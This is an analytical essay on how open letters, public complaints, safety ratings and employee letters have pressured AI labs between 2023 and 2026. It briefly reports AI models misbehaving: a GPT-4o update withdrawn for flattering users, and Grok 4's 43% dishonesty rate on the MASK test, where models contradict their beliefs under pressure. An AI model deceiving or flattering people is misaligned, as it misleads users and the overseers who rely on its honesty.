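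In May, **Google**'s *Introducing PaLM 2* (Google, 2023) said that the new model was already in production and that a successor called Gemini was "still in training". Training Gemini is the clearest case of a lab doing what the letter had asked it not to do, assuming that Google was aiming beyond GPT-4, as a company trying to catch up presumably would.

The same request would therefore have burdened Google much more than OpenAI. OpenAI had just finished a model and had no successor under way, while Google would have had to stop work on its main competitor to GPT-4. A limit set at the level of the market leader's newest product preserves the leader's advantage, which gives every other lab a reason to suspect the proposal, whatever its views on safety.

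Meta released Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download. The pause letter didn't cover Llama 2 because it was weaker than GPT-4, but Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, objected to giving away dangerous technology. Anthropic did not announce a pause.

By October, Gizmodo's *Remember That Letter Calling for a Pause on AI?* (2023) had answered its own headline with "It Didn't Work" and compared the supposed pause to a starting gun. This seems a fair description of the industry's mood, since Meta and Amazon had both moved resources into AI in the preceding months.

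But the release record can't show whether the letter had an effect. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before deploying it. If the company had started training a successor the day the letter appeared and tested it for as long, it could not have released the new model before the proposed six-month pause ended. The lack of a new OpenAI model that summer would therefore not show that the letter had worked. Whether any lab released a model stronger than GPT-4 by September depended mostly on schedules set before anyone signed the letter. The evidence that the letter failed is that no lab announced a pause and Google kept training.

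### The claim that the letter was really about regulation

Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had not expected the companies to stop. He said many corporate leaders had told him privately that they wanted a pause, but "no company can pause alone". He still considered the letter a success because it had made expressing alarm about AI socially acceptable, and he pointed to hearings in the US Senate and an upcoming summit in Britain.

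Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, gave a gloomier account on behalf of the institute a year after the letter was published. He wrote that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". He welcomed an executive order by President Biden, the declaration that 28 countries signed at the British summit, and the European Union's AI Act.

Regulation was one of the institute's aims from the beginning, not one it claimed only afterward. In a list of answers from 31 March 2023, the institute described the "central hope" as a pause in which the racing companies would coordinate on safety, but it also argued that the letter could "help channel the political will" for regulation. The letter included a government moratorium as a fallback and a list of laws to pass, and several of the people Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had signed to reach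 politicians. The institute did not get the pause it had hoped for.

Of the policies Aguirre listed, the letter is least likely to have brought about the EU's AI Act, because the European Commission had proposed it in 2021. In its answers of March 2023, the institute mentioned the Act among the measures it had already supported. The letter could at most have influenced the final negotiations.

Biden's executive order and the summit came after the letter. The order directed developers to share safety test results with the government, which loosely resembles the oversight the letter had asked for. But officials had many other reasons to act in 2023. Millions of people had started using ChatGPT, and in May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met Biden to discuss regulation. The countries at the summit promised to cooperate on safe development but did not promise to stop anything.

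The letter's influence is clearer in the Senate hearing of 16 May. Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses whether labs should pause for six months, as the signatories had urged. He described the letter as a call to halt "any further AI development", and Gary Marcus, a researcher who had signed it, corrected him. When asked whether he supported the moratorium, Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and would rather stop companies from deploying models widely until they could make a good case that the models were safe. IBM's witness doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley then moved on to whether people should be able to sue AI companies.

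Within two months, the letter had reached a senator and forced the head of OpenAI to state his training plans in public. But its demand failed at the same point, because the one signatory on the panel would not defend it as written.

The institute also reported that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, used the letter within days to press governments to adopt its AI ethics principles faster. This link is more direct than the others, though UNESCO already wanted this before the letter.

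The letter probably helped make AI risk a respectable subject for politicians in 2023. But nobody has shown that any of these policies would not have happened without it, and by Aguirre's own account the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned" a year later.

### Did it advertise the technology or distract from present harms?

Many researchers who study bias, surveillance and labour conditions in AI disliked the letter. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan titled their reply "A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks". According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all the critics complained that the letter and the extinction statement that followed in May neglected the problems AI was already causing. The paper also quotes the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson calling the May statement "openly regulatory interference".

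One complaint is that such warnings work as advertising, because investors and customers may take the claim that a product might outsmart humanity as a sign that it is impressive. The letter described AI systems as "human-competitive" and labs as building "ever more powerful digital minds", language that might also have suited the labs' marketing. The institute replied that the progress was real, and admitted that it might be wrong about where that progress was heading. AI systems have become far more capable since then, so the prediction was not empty hype, though even an accurate warning can attract money.

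It is unclear whether the pause letter increased investment in AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that ChatGPT increased interest and investment in AI, and that this growth then increased fears of catastrophe. If so, fear and investment rose together, but the fear did not cause the investment. However, if ChatGPT explains the investment that followed the letter, it may equally explain the hearings and the summit, which would weaken the case made by the letter's defenders.

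The other complaint is that talk of extinction takes attention away from people harmed by AI today. The letter did mention propaganda and lost jobs, and its first footnote cites a paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The institute added that it had supported rules against present harms and that the two concerns were "not mutually exclusive".

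An experiment by Hoes and Gilardi supports that reply. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. It also notes that this leaves open what happens to research funding, expertise and regulators' time. Distraction would do the most damage there, because a small agency may have to choose which risks to work on even if individual people can worry about both.

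The Senate hearing is a small test of whether the letter pushed present harms off the agenda. It was an official event with limited time, held soon after the letter, and a senator brought the letter up. Most of the questions were about elections, copyright, privacy, children and jobs. Towards the end Marcus remarked that they had "hardly talked at all about long-term risks", and Altman agreed that they had spent most of the time on current ones. The letter had not displaced present harms that morning, though one hearing can't show how it affected policy over years.

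### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that the world should treat the danger of AI wiping out humanity as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contained no specific request.

More than 350 people had signed the statement at launch, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Microsoft executives also signed, but Meta's leaders did not, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that the statement was kept short to unite experts who disagreed about the details. He had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message".

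Campaigns seldom get their targets to sign, but the three chief executives could sign this statement because it required nothing of them. None of them offered to delay a model. Google was still training Gemini, and Altman had told the Senate two weeks earlier that he saw no reason not to train the next model when the time came. The statement had no more immediate effect on release decisions than the pause letter, which is unsurprising because the statement contained no request to the labs.

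The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* had a different purpose. It explains that the signatories wanted to create "common knowledge" that many experts took the worst risks seriously, meaning that everyone would know this and know that the others knew it. Such knowledge could help in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm slows down if it expects its rival to. But signing required no sacrifice, so a signature is weak evidence of fear. A lab chief who sincerely wanted to slow down and one who only wanted to seem responsible would both have signed.

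The heads of three labs had signed a warning about extinction, which helped later campaigners by making it hard for the labs' leaders to dismiss the subject as science fiction. Aguirre cited the companies' "joint statements" against them the following year. In 2025 Russell defended another appeal by noting that the developers themselves said their technology might cause human extinction.

### The superintelligence statement of October 2025

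The Future of Life Institute also issued that appeal, on 22 October 2025. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that labs could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supported building it. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

The signatories were a much stranger mixture than in 2023. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names the Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) adds Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, along with five Nobel laureates and several evangelical leaders. The announcement did not list the head of any frontier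 lab.

The call to halt development of superintelligent AI had more than 800 signatures at launch, according to The Nation (Thailand)'s *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI*, and more than 15,000 by that evening, according to the Future of Life Institute. A Center for AI Safety newsletter soon put the total above 50,000 and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. By August 2026 it had 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter.

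Alongside the statement, the institute published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That 95% must include people who had no opinion or wanted only modest rules, so the 64% is a better guide to public opinion. It is still a large majority, and lawmakers are more likely to notice a majority of voters than a list of celebrities.

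The statement would have restricted the labs less in the short run than a pause, even though "prohibition" is a stronger word. Nobody had built superintelligence in 2025, so a company could release its next few models without violating the prohibition. The statement also didn't specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus or the public had agreed. Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", though some other signatories probably thought they were calling for one.

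No government had prohibited superintelligence by late 2026, but world leaders at the United Nations called in September for restraint in the race to build it. The institute welcomed their calls for pacing but complained that they lacked practical solutions. By then the employee letter of July and that summer's security incidents had changed the debate, so little of the credit belongs to the statement.

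### Sharp demands and long lists of names

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | No training above GPT-4's level for at least six months | None beyond treating the risk as a priority | No superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public approves |
| Addressed to | All AI labs, then governments | Nobody in particular | Nobody by name, though a prohibition would need governments |
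| Signatories | 31,810, few from leading labs | More than 350 at launch, including three lab chiefs | 134,015, with no frontier lab chief in the announcement |
| Response | No lab announced a pause | Lab chiefs signed and carried on | No prohibition by late 2026 |

Every extra demand in a letter gives somebody a reason not to sign. Suppose 1,000 experts are considering a letter, and each demand puts off a different 100 of them. The letter gets 900 signatures with one demand and 500 with five. Hendrycks cut his text to a single sentence for this reason, and he got signatures from people whose obligations to their own staff and investors would have kept them from signing a call to stop training.

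Real signatories are less fussy than the ones in this example. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, told Struckman and Kupiec that "you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this" and that he had weighed it up. This is how the pause letter could make a sharp demand and still get a long list of signatories. The problem appeared later, when a senator asked a signatory whether he supported the demand and a debate organiser couldn't find anyone to argue for it. A lab can safely ignore signatories if it suspects they don't want what they asked for.

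A demand about the distant future also attracts more signatures than an immediate one. Opposing a machine that nobody has built is easier than telling Google to stop a training run this week, because no customer or employee loses anything yet. The superintelligence statement could therefore use severe language and still appeal to both Bannon and Rice. But a lab can't break a rule that doesn't yet apply to it, so critics can't use such a statement to object to the lab's next release.

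The pause letter had the better kind of demand for influencing a particular release. It named an activity and a length of time, and Altman had to answer it with a statement about his plans that people could later check. But it lacked support from people the labs depended on. Some of those people signed the extinction statement, but it placed no demands on them.

Organisers could avoid part of this problem by asking each signatory which parts of a letter they support. Executives might then learn that, say, 30,000 people were worried and 4,000 of them wanted training to stop. A senator who questioned one of the 4,000 would also get a clear answer.

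## Complaints about particular AI releases and missing safety reports

The letters of 2023 and 2025 made demands of the whole industry. Other critics have complained about individual models and asked the company responsible for something it could do within weeks, such as publishing a safety report or restricting a feature. Companies have met quite a few of these demands, but hardly any of the complaints came early enough to affect a model's release date.

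### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google, xAI and other labs signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it, and to explain whether and how governments and other outsiders took part in the assessment. The commitments were voluntary, and no country enforced them.

On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use Gemini 2.5 Pro for free but published nothing about safety testing. PauseAI, a campaign group, gives a timeline of what followed in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said the model had no model card because the release was "experimental". On 9 April *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) said that Google appeared to have broken its promises. Google would not tell Nolan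 and Kahn whether the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had tested this one. On 16 April, 22 days after the release, Google published a six-page model card. It told Fortune that any suggestion it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate".

The card appeared a week after the article, but Google may simply have published it on schedule. Google also offered a "preview" version of the model that day, and its earlier excuse implied that a card would follow once the model was no longer experimental. A small edit to the card is better evidence that pressure had an effect. The original did not mention outside testing, and on 28 April Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. Reporters had been asking about outside testing, so their questions probably prompted the edit, although readers learned very little from it.

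On 29 August, sixty British lawmakers called Google's conduct "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public" in an open letter that PauseAI published (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a set timetable, and to name its outside testers and say when they did their testing.

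By then the model had been available for 157 days, and Google had already published a longer report in late June. The letter did lead Google to disclose one new fact. Google replied that the UK institute and other outside groups checked its models and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception", answering the question it had avoided in April. It did not say whether the institute had tested the model before or after the release. According to Nolan, Google did not accept the lawmakers' definition of deployment or promise a timetable in its reply.

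The definition may have been the most important of the three requests, because labs choose the labels that decide whether a report is due. Google called its model experimental, and OpenAI said it would not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because the model was "not a frontier model". Outsiders can dispute these labels for months, but anyone can see when a model becomes available to the public. If a lab also agreed to publish its report by that day, an unfinished report would delay the launch. The lawmakers asked only for a set timetable, though, and Google could have satisfied that request with a report a month after launch.

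### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's *Grok 4*, a catalogue page for the model. The day before, a previous version of Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The new model came without a system card, as Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out on 10 July.

Researchers at two rival labs soon complained too. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the lack of documentation "reckless" and wondered which tests xAI had run. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 17 July that xAI had not answered questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but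 he gave no results.

Barak admitted that he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor. Rivals do gain from embarrassing xAI, and OpenAI and Google had also released models that year before publishing their safety reports. But readers didn't have to trust the critics, since anyone could check whether xAI had published a safety report.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, 42 days after the release. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* describes it as the company's first. It answered Marks's question, and some of the answers were alarming. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the two versions of Grok 4 scored 60% and 71%, while human experts scored 22.1%. xAI said that it had added filters to block help with biological weapons. Customers had therefore been using the model for six weeks before the public could read this. The card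 does not show what xAI knew on launch day, because it reports tests of the versions on sale in August.

xAI published a risk management framework at about the same time. One of its conditions for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4's rate was 43%. AI Lab Watch objected that the test has almost nothing to do with the catastrophic loss of control it was supposed to guard against. The critics had asked for documents, and xAI gave them documents with a limit that its model already met.

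European law could also explain the timing. The European Union's rules for makers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and Grok 4 was available there, according to xAI's card. But *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the law requires developers to tell the public fairly little. The law therefore better explains why xAI wrote these documents in August than why it published them. The criticism probably had some influence on publication, although xAI has not said so.

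xAI kept publishing these reports, releasing its *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September, its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* in November and its *Grok 4.20 System Card* in April 2026. But in December 2025 xAI (2025) stated that its framework complied with California's new transparency law, so it had a reason to keep publishing apart from the July complaints. The purpose of the cards may also be changing. In the Grok 4.20 card, xAI set out to assess the model's "safety profile", whereas it describes the primary purpose of the Grok 4.5 card as detailing the model's capabilities "to inform where this model is most useful".

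### GPT-4o, Sora 2, Grok's images and adult mode

The fastest concession came after users demanded an old model back. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested online, and some said they had lost a friend. The next day, Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and OpenAI did so within days.

No legal threat pushed OpenAI to restore GPT-4o. Its reputational and business reasons were almost the same, because the angry people were paying customers who could cancel at once. Restoring a finished model also took little work. But the protest may well have made ChatGPT less safe. OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April because it flattered users too much, and some of the protesters were attached to the model in a way that worried safety researchers. Public pressure can push a lab towards a riskier product if that is what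 its customers want. The victory was temporary, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, along with an app for it, on 30 September 2025. People soon used it to make videos of dead celebrities, including offensive ones of Martin Luther King Jr. On 16 October, OpenAI acted on a request from King's estate and stopped the app from depicting him. Four days later, it announced stronger protections for people's voices and likenesses in a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies.

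Embarrassment mattered here, but these critics could also take legal action. Many American states let people control the commercial use of their likeness, and some extend that right to a dead person's heirs. OpenAI also had a business reason to keep actors and their agents happy, because it wanted to work with Hollywood. The effect of the public outcry can't be separated from these legal and business pressures, and the estate and the union would have had a strong case without it. OpenAI kept the app running throughout the dispute.

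Legal pressure was even stronger over Grok's images. In early January 2026, people on Musk's social network X were asking Grok to undress women in photographs, and some of the images showed children. On 9 January X limited Grok's image generation there to paying subscribers, which hardly addressed the complaint because subscribers could still make the images. On 14 January X came much closer to addressing it by saying it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to show them in revealing clothes.

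Between those two dates, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and Ofcom, the British regulator that enforces online safety law, opened a formal investigation. Ofcom had already contacted the company before the restriction of 9 January. Public disgust helped prompt regulators to act, but X also faced possible fines and the loss of entire national markets, so this is weak evidence of what shaming can do without legal pressure.

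ChatGPT's adult mode is the one case in which critics objected before launch. Altman first discussed the feature publicly in October 2025, and OpenAI delayed it several times. By 26 March 2026 the company had paused it indefinitely, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”* (2026). Employees, advisers and investors had objected, and one adviser warned that OpenAI could end up with a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of such conversations before deciding.

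A lab depends on all three of these groups, so they had more influence than most people who sign open letters. Legal risk probably counted too, since families were already suing OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides. OpenAI also had a business reason to stop adult mode. It was losing ground to Anthropic and Google, and managers were cutting side projects to concentrate on coding and business customers. In the same period it cut back or dropped Sora and Instant Checkout, a shopping feature. Instant Checkout had caused no comparable moral outcry, so the change of strategy might have been enough to stop adult mode as well. The objections probably made adult mode easier to give up, and they may explain the earlier delays better than they explain the final decision.

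### What the ratings show over time

Attention to a complaint about one model usually fades within weeks. Ratings are published every few months and compare companies, so they could in principle have a more lasting effect.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025.

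Part of the rise came from a change of method. In 2023 the researchers looked for public information, but in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. Companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 points. This is good evidence that the index led to disclosures, because companies made them in reports written for it. It is weaker evidence that shaming did, since a polite request and months of correspondence may have mattered more than the fear of a low rank.

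The fall is also partly due to the 2025 edition's new and often stricter criteria. But companies had become less cooperative too. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025. Some companies also stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

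Six companies appear in all three editions. All six improved in 2024 and declined in 2025, and their average ended about 7 points higher than in 2023. Over the whole period, AI21 Labs gained 41 points and Amazon gained 27, while OpenAI lost 13 and Meta lost 23. Those last two had the highest scores of the six in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

In 2025 only four of the 13 companies tested their model for risks before release and published the results when it came out. Wan and colleagues point out that good capability results attract customers, while results about risk can lead to lawsuits. They also found that the five members of an industry safety group, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all ranked in the middle, and suggest that big labs want to avoid a humiliating score but gain little from an excellent one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to other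 businesses, which have a reason to ask questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, publishes the AI Safety Index, a broader rating in which experts grade each company on matters such as risk testing, safety frameworks and whistleblowing. When the first edition appeared in December 2024, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said its purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to *Future of Life Institute AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum. A summary of the fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), says the index works by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

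The table shows the grades of five companies and, where the institute gave them, their scores on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The 2024 grades come from United Nations University.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
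| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D− | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |

All five improved after the first edition, but progress has mostly stopped since. The average score of the seven companies in all of the last three editions rose from 1.40 to 1.64, then fell to 1.47. Small changes mean little, because a handful of experts assign the grades and choose their own weights. The latest edition also added two criteria, on military use and how companies respond to serious incidents, which may have lowered some scores.

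Companies can raise some of their marks by cooperating with the institute. The grade for information sharing depends partly on whether a company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the superintelligence statement of October 2025. A lab could do both without making any model safer. Between the last two editions, Google DeepMind's grade in this category rose from C to B−, while xAI's fell from C to D even though it had begun to publish model cards.

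In the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came near a dangerous threshold. Over the same period, these four and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The pledges were weakened even though a campaign group was grading the companies twice a year. The grades may still have slowed the weakening, but there is no group of ungraded frontier labs to compare these companies with.

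### How often the complaints moved a release date

| Case | Release | Complaint | Response | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 9 April; lawmakers' letter 29 August | Card 16 April, edited 28 April | Google's own schedule |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | From 10 July | Card dated 20 August | European law |
| GPT-4o | Removed 7 August 2025 | Immediately | Restored within days | Fear of losing subscribers |
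| Sora 2 | 30 September 2025 | October | Limits on 16 and 20 October | Likeness rights, deals with Hollywood |
| Grok's images | Already available | Early January 2026 | Limits on 9 and 14 January | Regulators, national bans |
| Adult mode | Never released | Before launch | Paused indefinitely by 26 March 2026 | Change of strategy, lawsuits |

In all six cases the company changed a document or a feature after people complained. Pressure from critics or users was clearly the main cause only for GPT-4o, though it probably contributed to the others. Like the four earlier product campaigns, these cases can't give a success rate, because they don't include every complaint. For example, safety researchers also criticised Meta's thin model card for Llama 4, and in late August 2025 Nolan still cited it, along with the missing report for GPT-4.1, as a sign that companies were disclosing less.

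None of the complaints delayed the launch of a model, but in five of the six cases people complained about something the company had already done, when there was no launch left to postpone. Only the critics of adult mode complained beforehand, and that is the only case that ended in a postponement. Complaints about safety reports are especially likely to come too late, since outsiders usually discover that a report is missing on the day the model appears. To affect the date, critics would have to ask for the report while the lab is still preparing the launch.

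A complaint made after a release could still affect when the company releases its next model. If Google or xAI now waits for its staff to finish a model card before launching, the complaints of 2025 may be delaying each new model by a few days, which nobody outside the company would notice.

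## Letters by a lab's own employees

Unlike most outside critics, a lab's employees know what it is building months before launch, and the lab can't finish the model without them. AI staff have used this advantage in three well-known letters, the most powerful of which did not ask for caution. The letters were about a military contract, a dismissed chief executive and the right to speak in public.

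### Why staff have leverage

Bargaining power depends on how much the other side would lose without an agreement, and how well you could manage without one. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, applied this idea to AI researchers and found them in a strong position. A company can't easily replace them or operate with only a few of them, while they can find similarly paid work elsewhere. In a 2019 interview that Belfield quotes, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind likewise advised researchers to "vote with their feet", because "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

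In its original calculation, Northlight treated resignations as a minor risk, with a 5% chance of losing $500 million. If a staff letter raised that chance above 32%, Northlight would delay its model even if customers and lawmakers ignored the letter. The lab's own engineers can raise the estimate that much by threatening to leave together, while outsiders would struggle to change any of its estimates by as much.

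Employees' threat to leave is fairly believable. In a small British survey that Belfield cites, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. Staff can also check what managers tell them, as Google employees did when they monitored the Dragonfly code. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) adds that employees can influence which systems a company builds.

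Belfield was less sure that the advantage would last. Few tech workers belonged to unions, many had signed non-disclosure agreements, and universities were training more AI specialists. Estimates of their number ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, so it was hard to say how scarce they were. Anything that makes researchers easier to replace, including automation of their work, would weaken their threat to leave.

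### Google and Project Maven

Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage, became public in March 2018. *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that about 4,000 employees signed a letter in April asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to end the work. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had more than 80,000 employees at the time, so roughly one in twenty signed.

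The Google employees who signed the letter warned that the project would "irreparably damage Google's brand and its ability to compete for talent", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. They also wanted an enforceable policy that Google would never build warfare technology, but they didn't threaten to resign together.

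Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The business of war* reports that Google first defended its work as "non-offensive", and that a spokesman said most people had signed before the company could explain itself. About a dozen employees then resigned. Wccftech's *Google Goes Through First Known Mass Resignations as Employees Quit* quotes one who told reporters that they "could not in good faith recommend anyone join Google". On 1 June, an executive told staff that Google would not seek to extend the contract. Six days later, the company published principles that ruled out technology whose purpose was to injure people.

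Google gave way about two months after the letter and two weeks after news of the resignations. Privacy International's *Google employees resign to protest work for US military* attributes the decision to the backlash, which seems right because Google had publicly defended the contract before changing its mind, and its concession closely matched the demand. But the concession was smaller than the demand, since Google kept working on Maven until the contract expired in 2019 and said it would continue working with militaries in other ways.

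Staff had no such success with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply Google and Amazon cloud services to the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers have signed letters and demonstrated since the companies agreed to it in May 2021, but the dispute was still unresolved in 2024. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) notes that the contract guaranteed continuous service and protected the project from outside pressure. Google could satisfy many of the Maven protesters by letting that contract run out, but it would have had to break the Nimbus contract to withdraw. Staff probably also have a better chance of delaying a model before the lab has promised it to customers.

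Even the victory over Maven was temporary. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Google's contract allows use for "any lawful government purpose". It also says the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to 王's *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (2026), a Chinese account of BBC interviews with tech workers.

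Some staff had tried to prevent this. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner says he took his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, and proposed a framework that the company never evaluated. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) says a Google director resigned over the military contracts in June. At least two DeepMind researchers followed in October. Google replied that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles.

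The outcome probably differed partly because more of Google's competitors were now doing the same work. OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had signed similar contracts, so an engineer could no longer avoid military projects by moving to one of them. The defence secretary had also made AI a priority for the armed forces. In 2018, two Google employees had already complained that fighting one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

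### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on Friday 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors holding out reinstated him and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

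The OpenAI employees who signed the letter had other jobs available. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that the signatories said Microsoft had assured them of "positions for all OpenAI employees", and that the head of Salesforce offered to match researchers' pay. The board was at first prepared to test whether they would quit, but within about two days of the letter it agreed to bring Altman back. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, attributes this reversal to the threat of losing so much talent. Three directors lost their seats, and their two replacements were reputed to be friendlier to investors.

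No other letter in this debate has achieved so much so quickly, but the staff had powerful allies. Microsoft's chief executive backed Altman throughout, and other investors were considering legal action against the board. Mira Murati, who had briefly replaced Altman, was the first to sign the letter. Senior managers, investors and almost all the staff wanted Altman back, and only a few directors opposed them. Employees asking for a delayed release would probably face opposition from some of those managers and investors, and so would probably achieve less than this letter did.

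The signatories accused OpenAI's directors of having "undermined our mission and company" and wanted Sam Altman back as chief executive. They weren't asking the company to be more careful, and the board hadn't dismissed Altman over a particular launch. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who voted for the dismissal and then signed the letter against it, later testified that executives had lacked correct information, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

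But the letter may have made it harder for OpenAI's board to be cautious later. The board can overrule executives on safety, and its directors had just learned what could happen if they used their authority against a popular chief executive. A director who wants to block a launch that most of the staff support now has a reason to hesitate. Staff who can stop a release can also stop someone else from delaying it, so their goals matter as well as their power.

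### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI, and the four who still did all signed anonymously. Those four would have been about half of one percent of OpenAI's staff even if it had still had only 770 employees.

The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more about their systems' risks than they had to disclose, and that employees were among the few people who could hold them to account. They asked the companies for four promises:

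1. Not to ban criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding pay or shares that an employee had already earned.
2. To set up an anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
3. To let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. Not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

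These promises would have made it easier for staff to object to a release later, perhaps while there was still time to change it, but none of them would have delayed a model by itself.

The letter's signers did not threaten to resign, and eight of the thirteen had already left their companies. They relied mainly on embarrassing the companies, but they could reveal very little. In an accompanying newspaper article, Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, made only one specific complaint, that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggests that the charges may have seemed thin because staff had signed agreements that stopped them from saying more.

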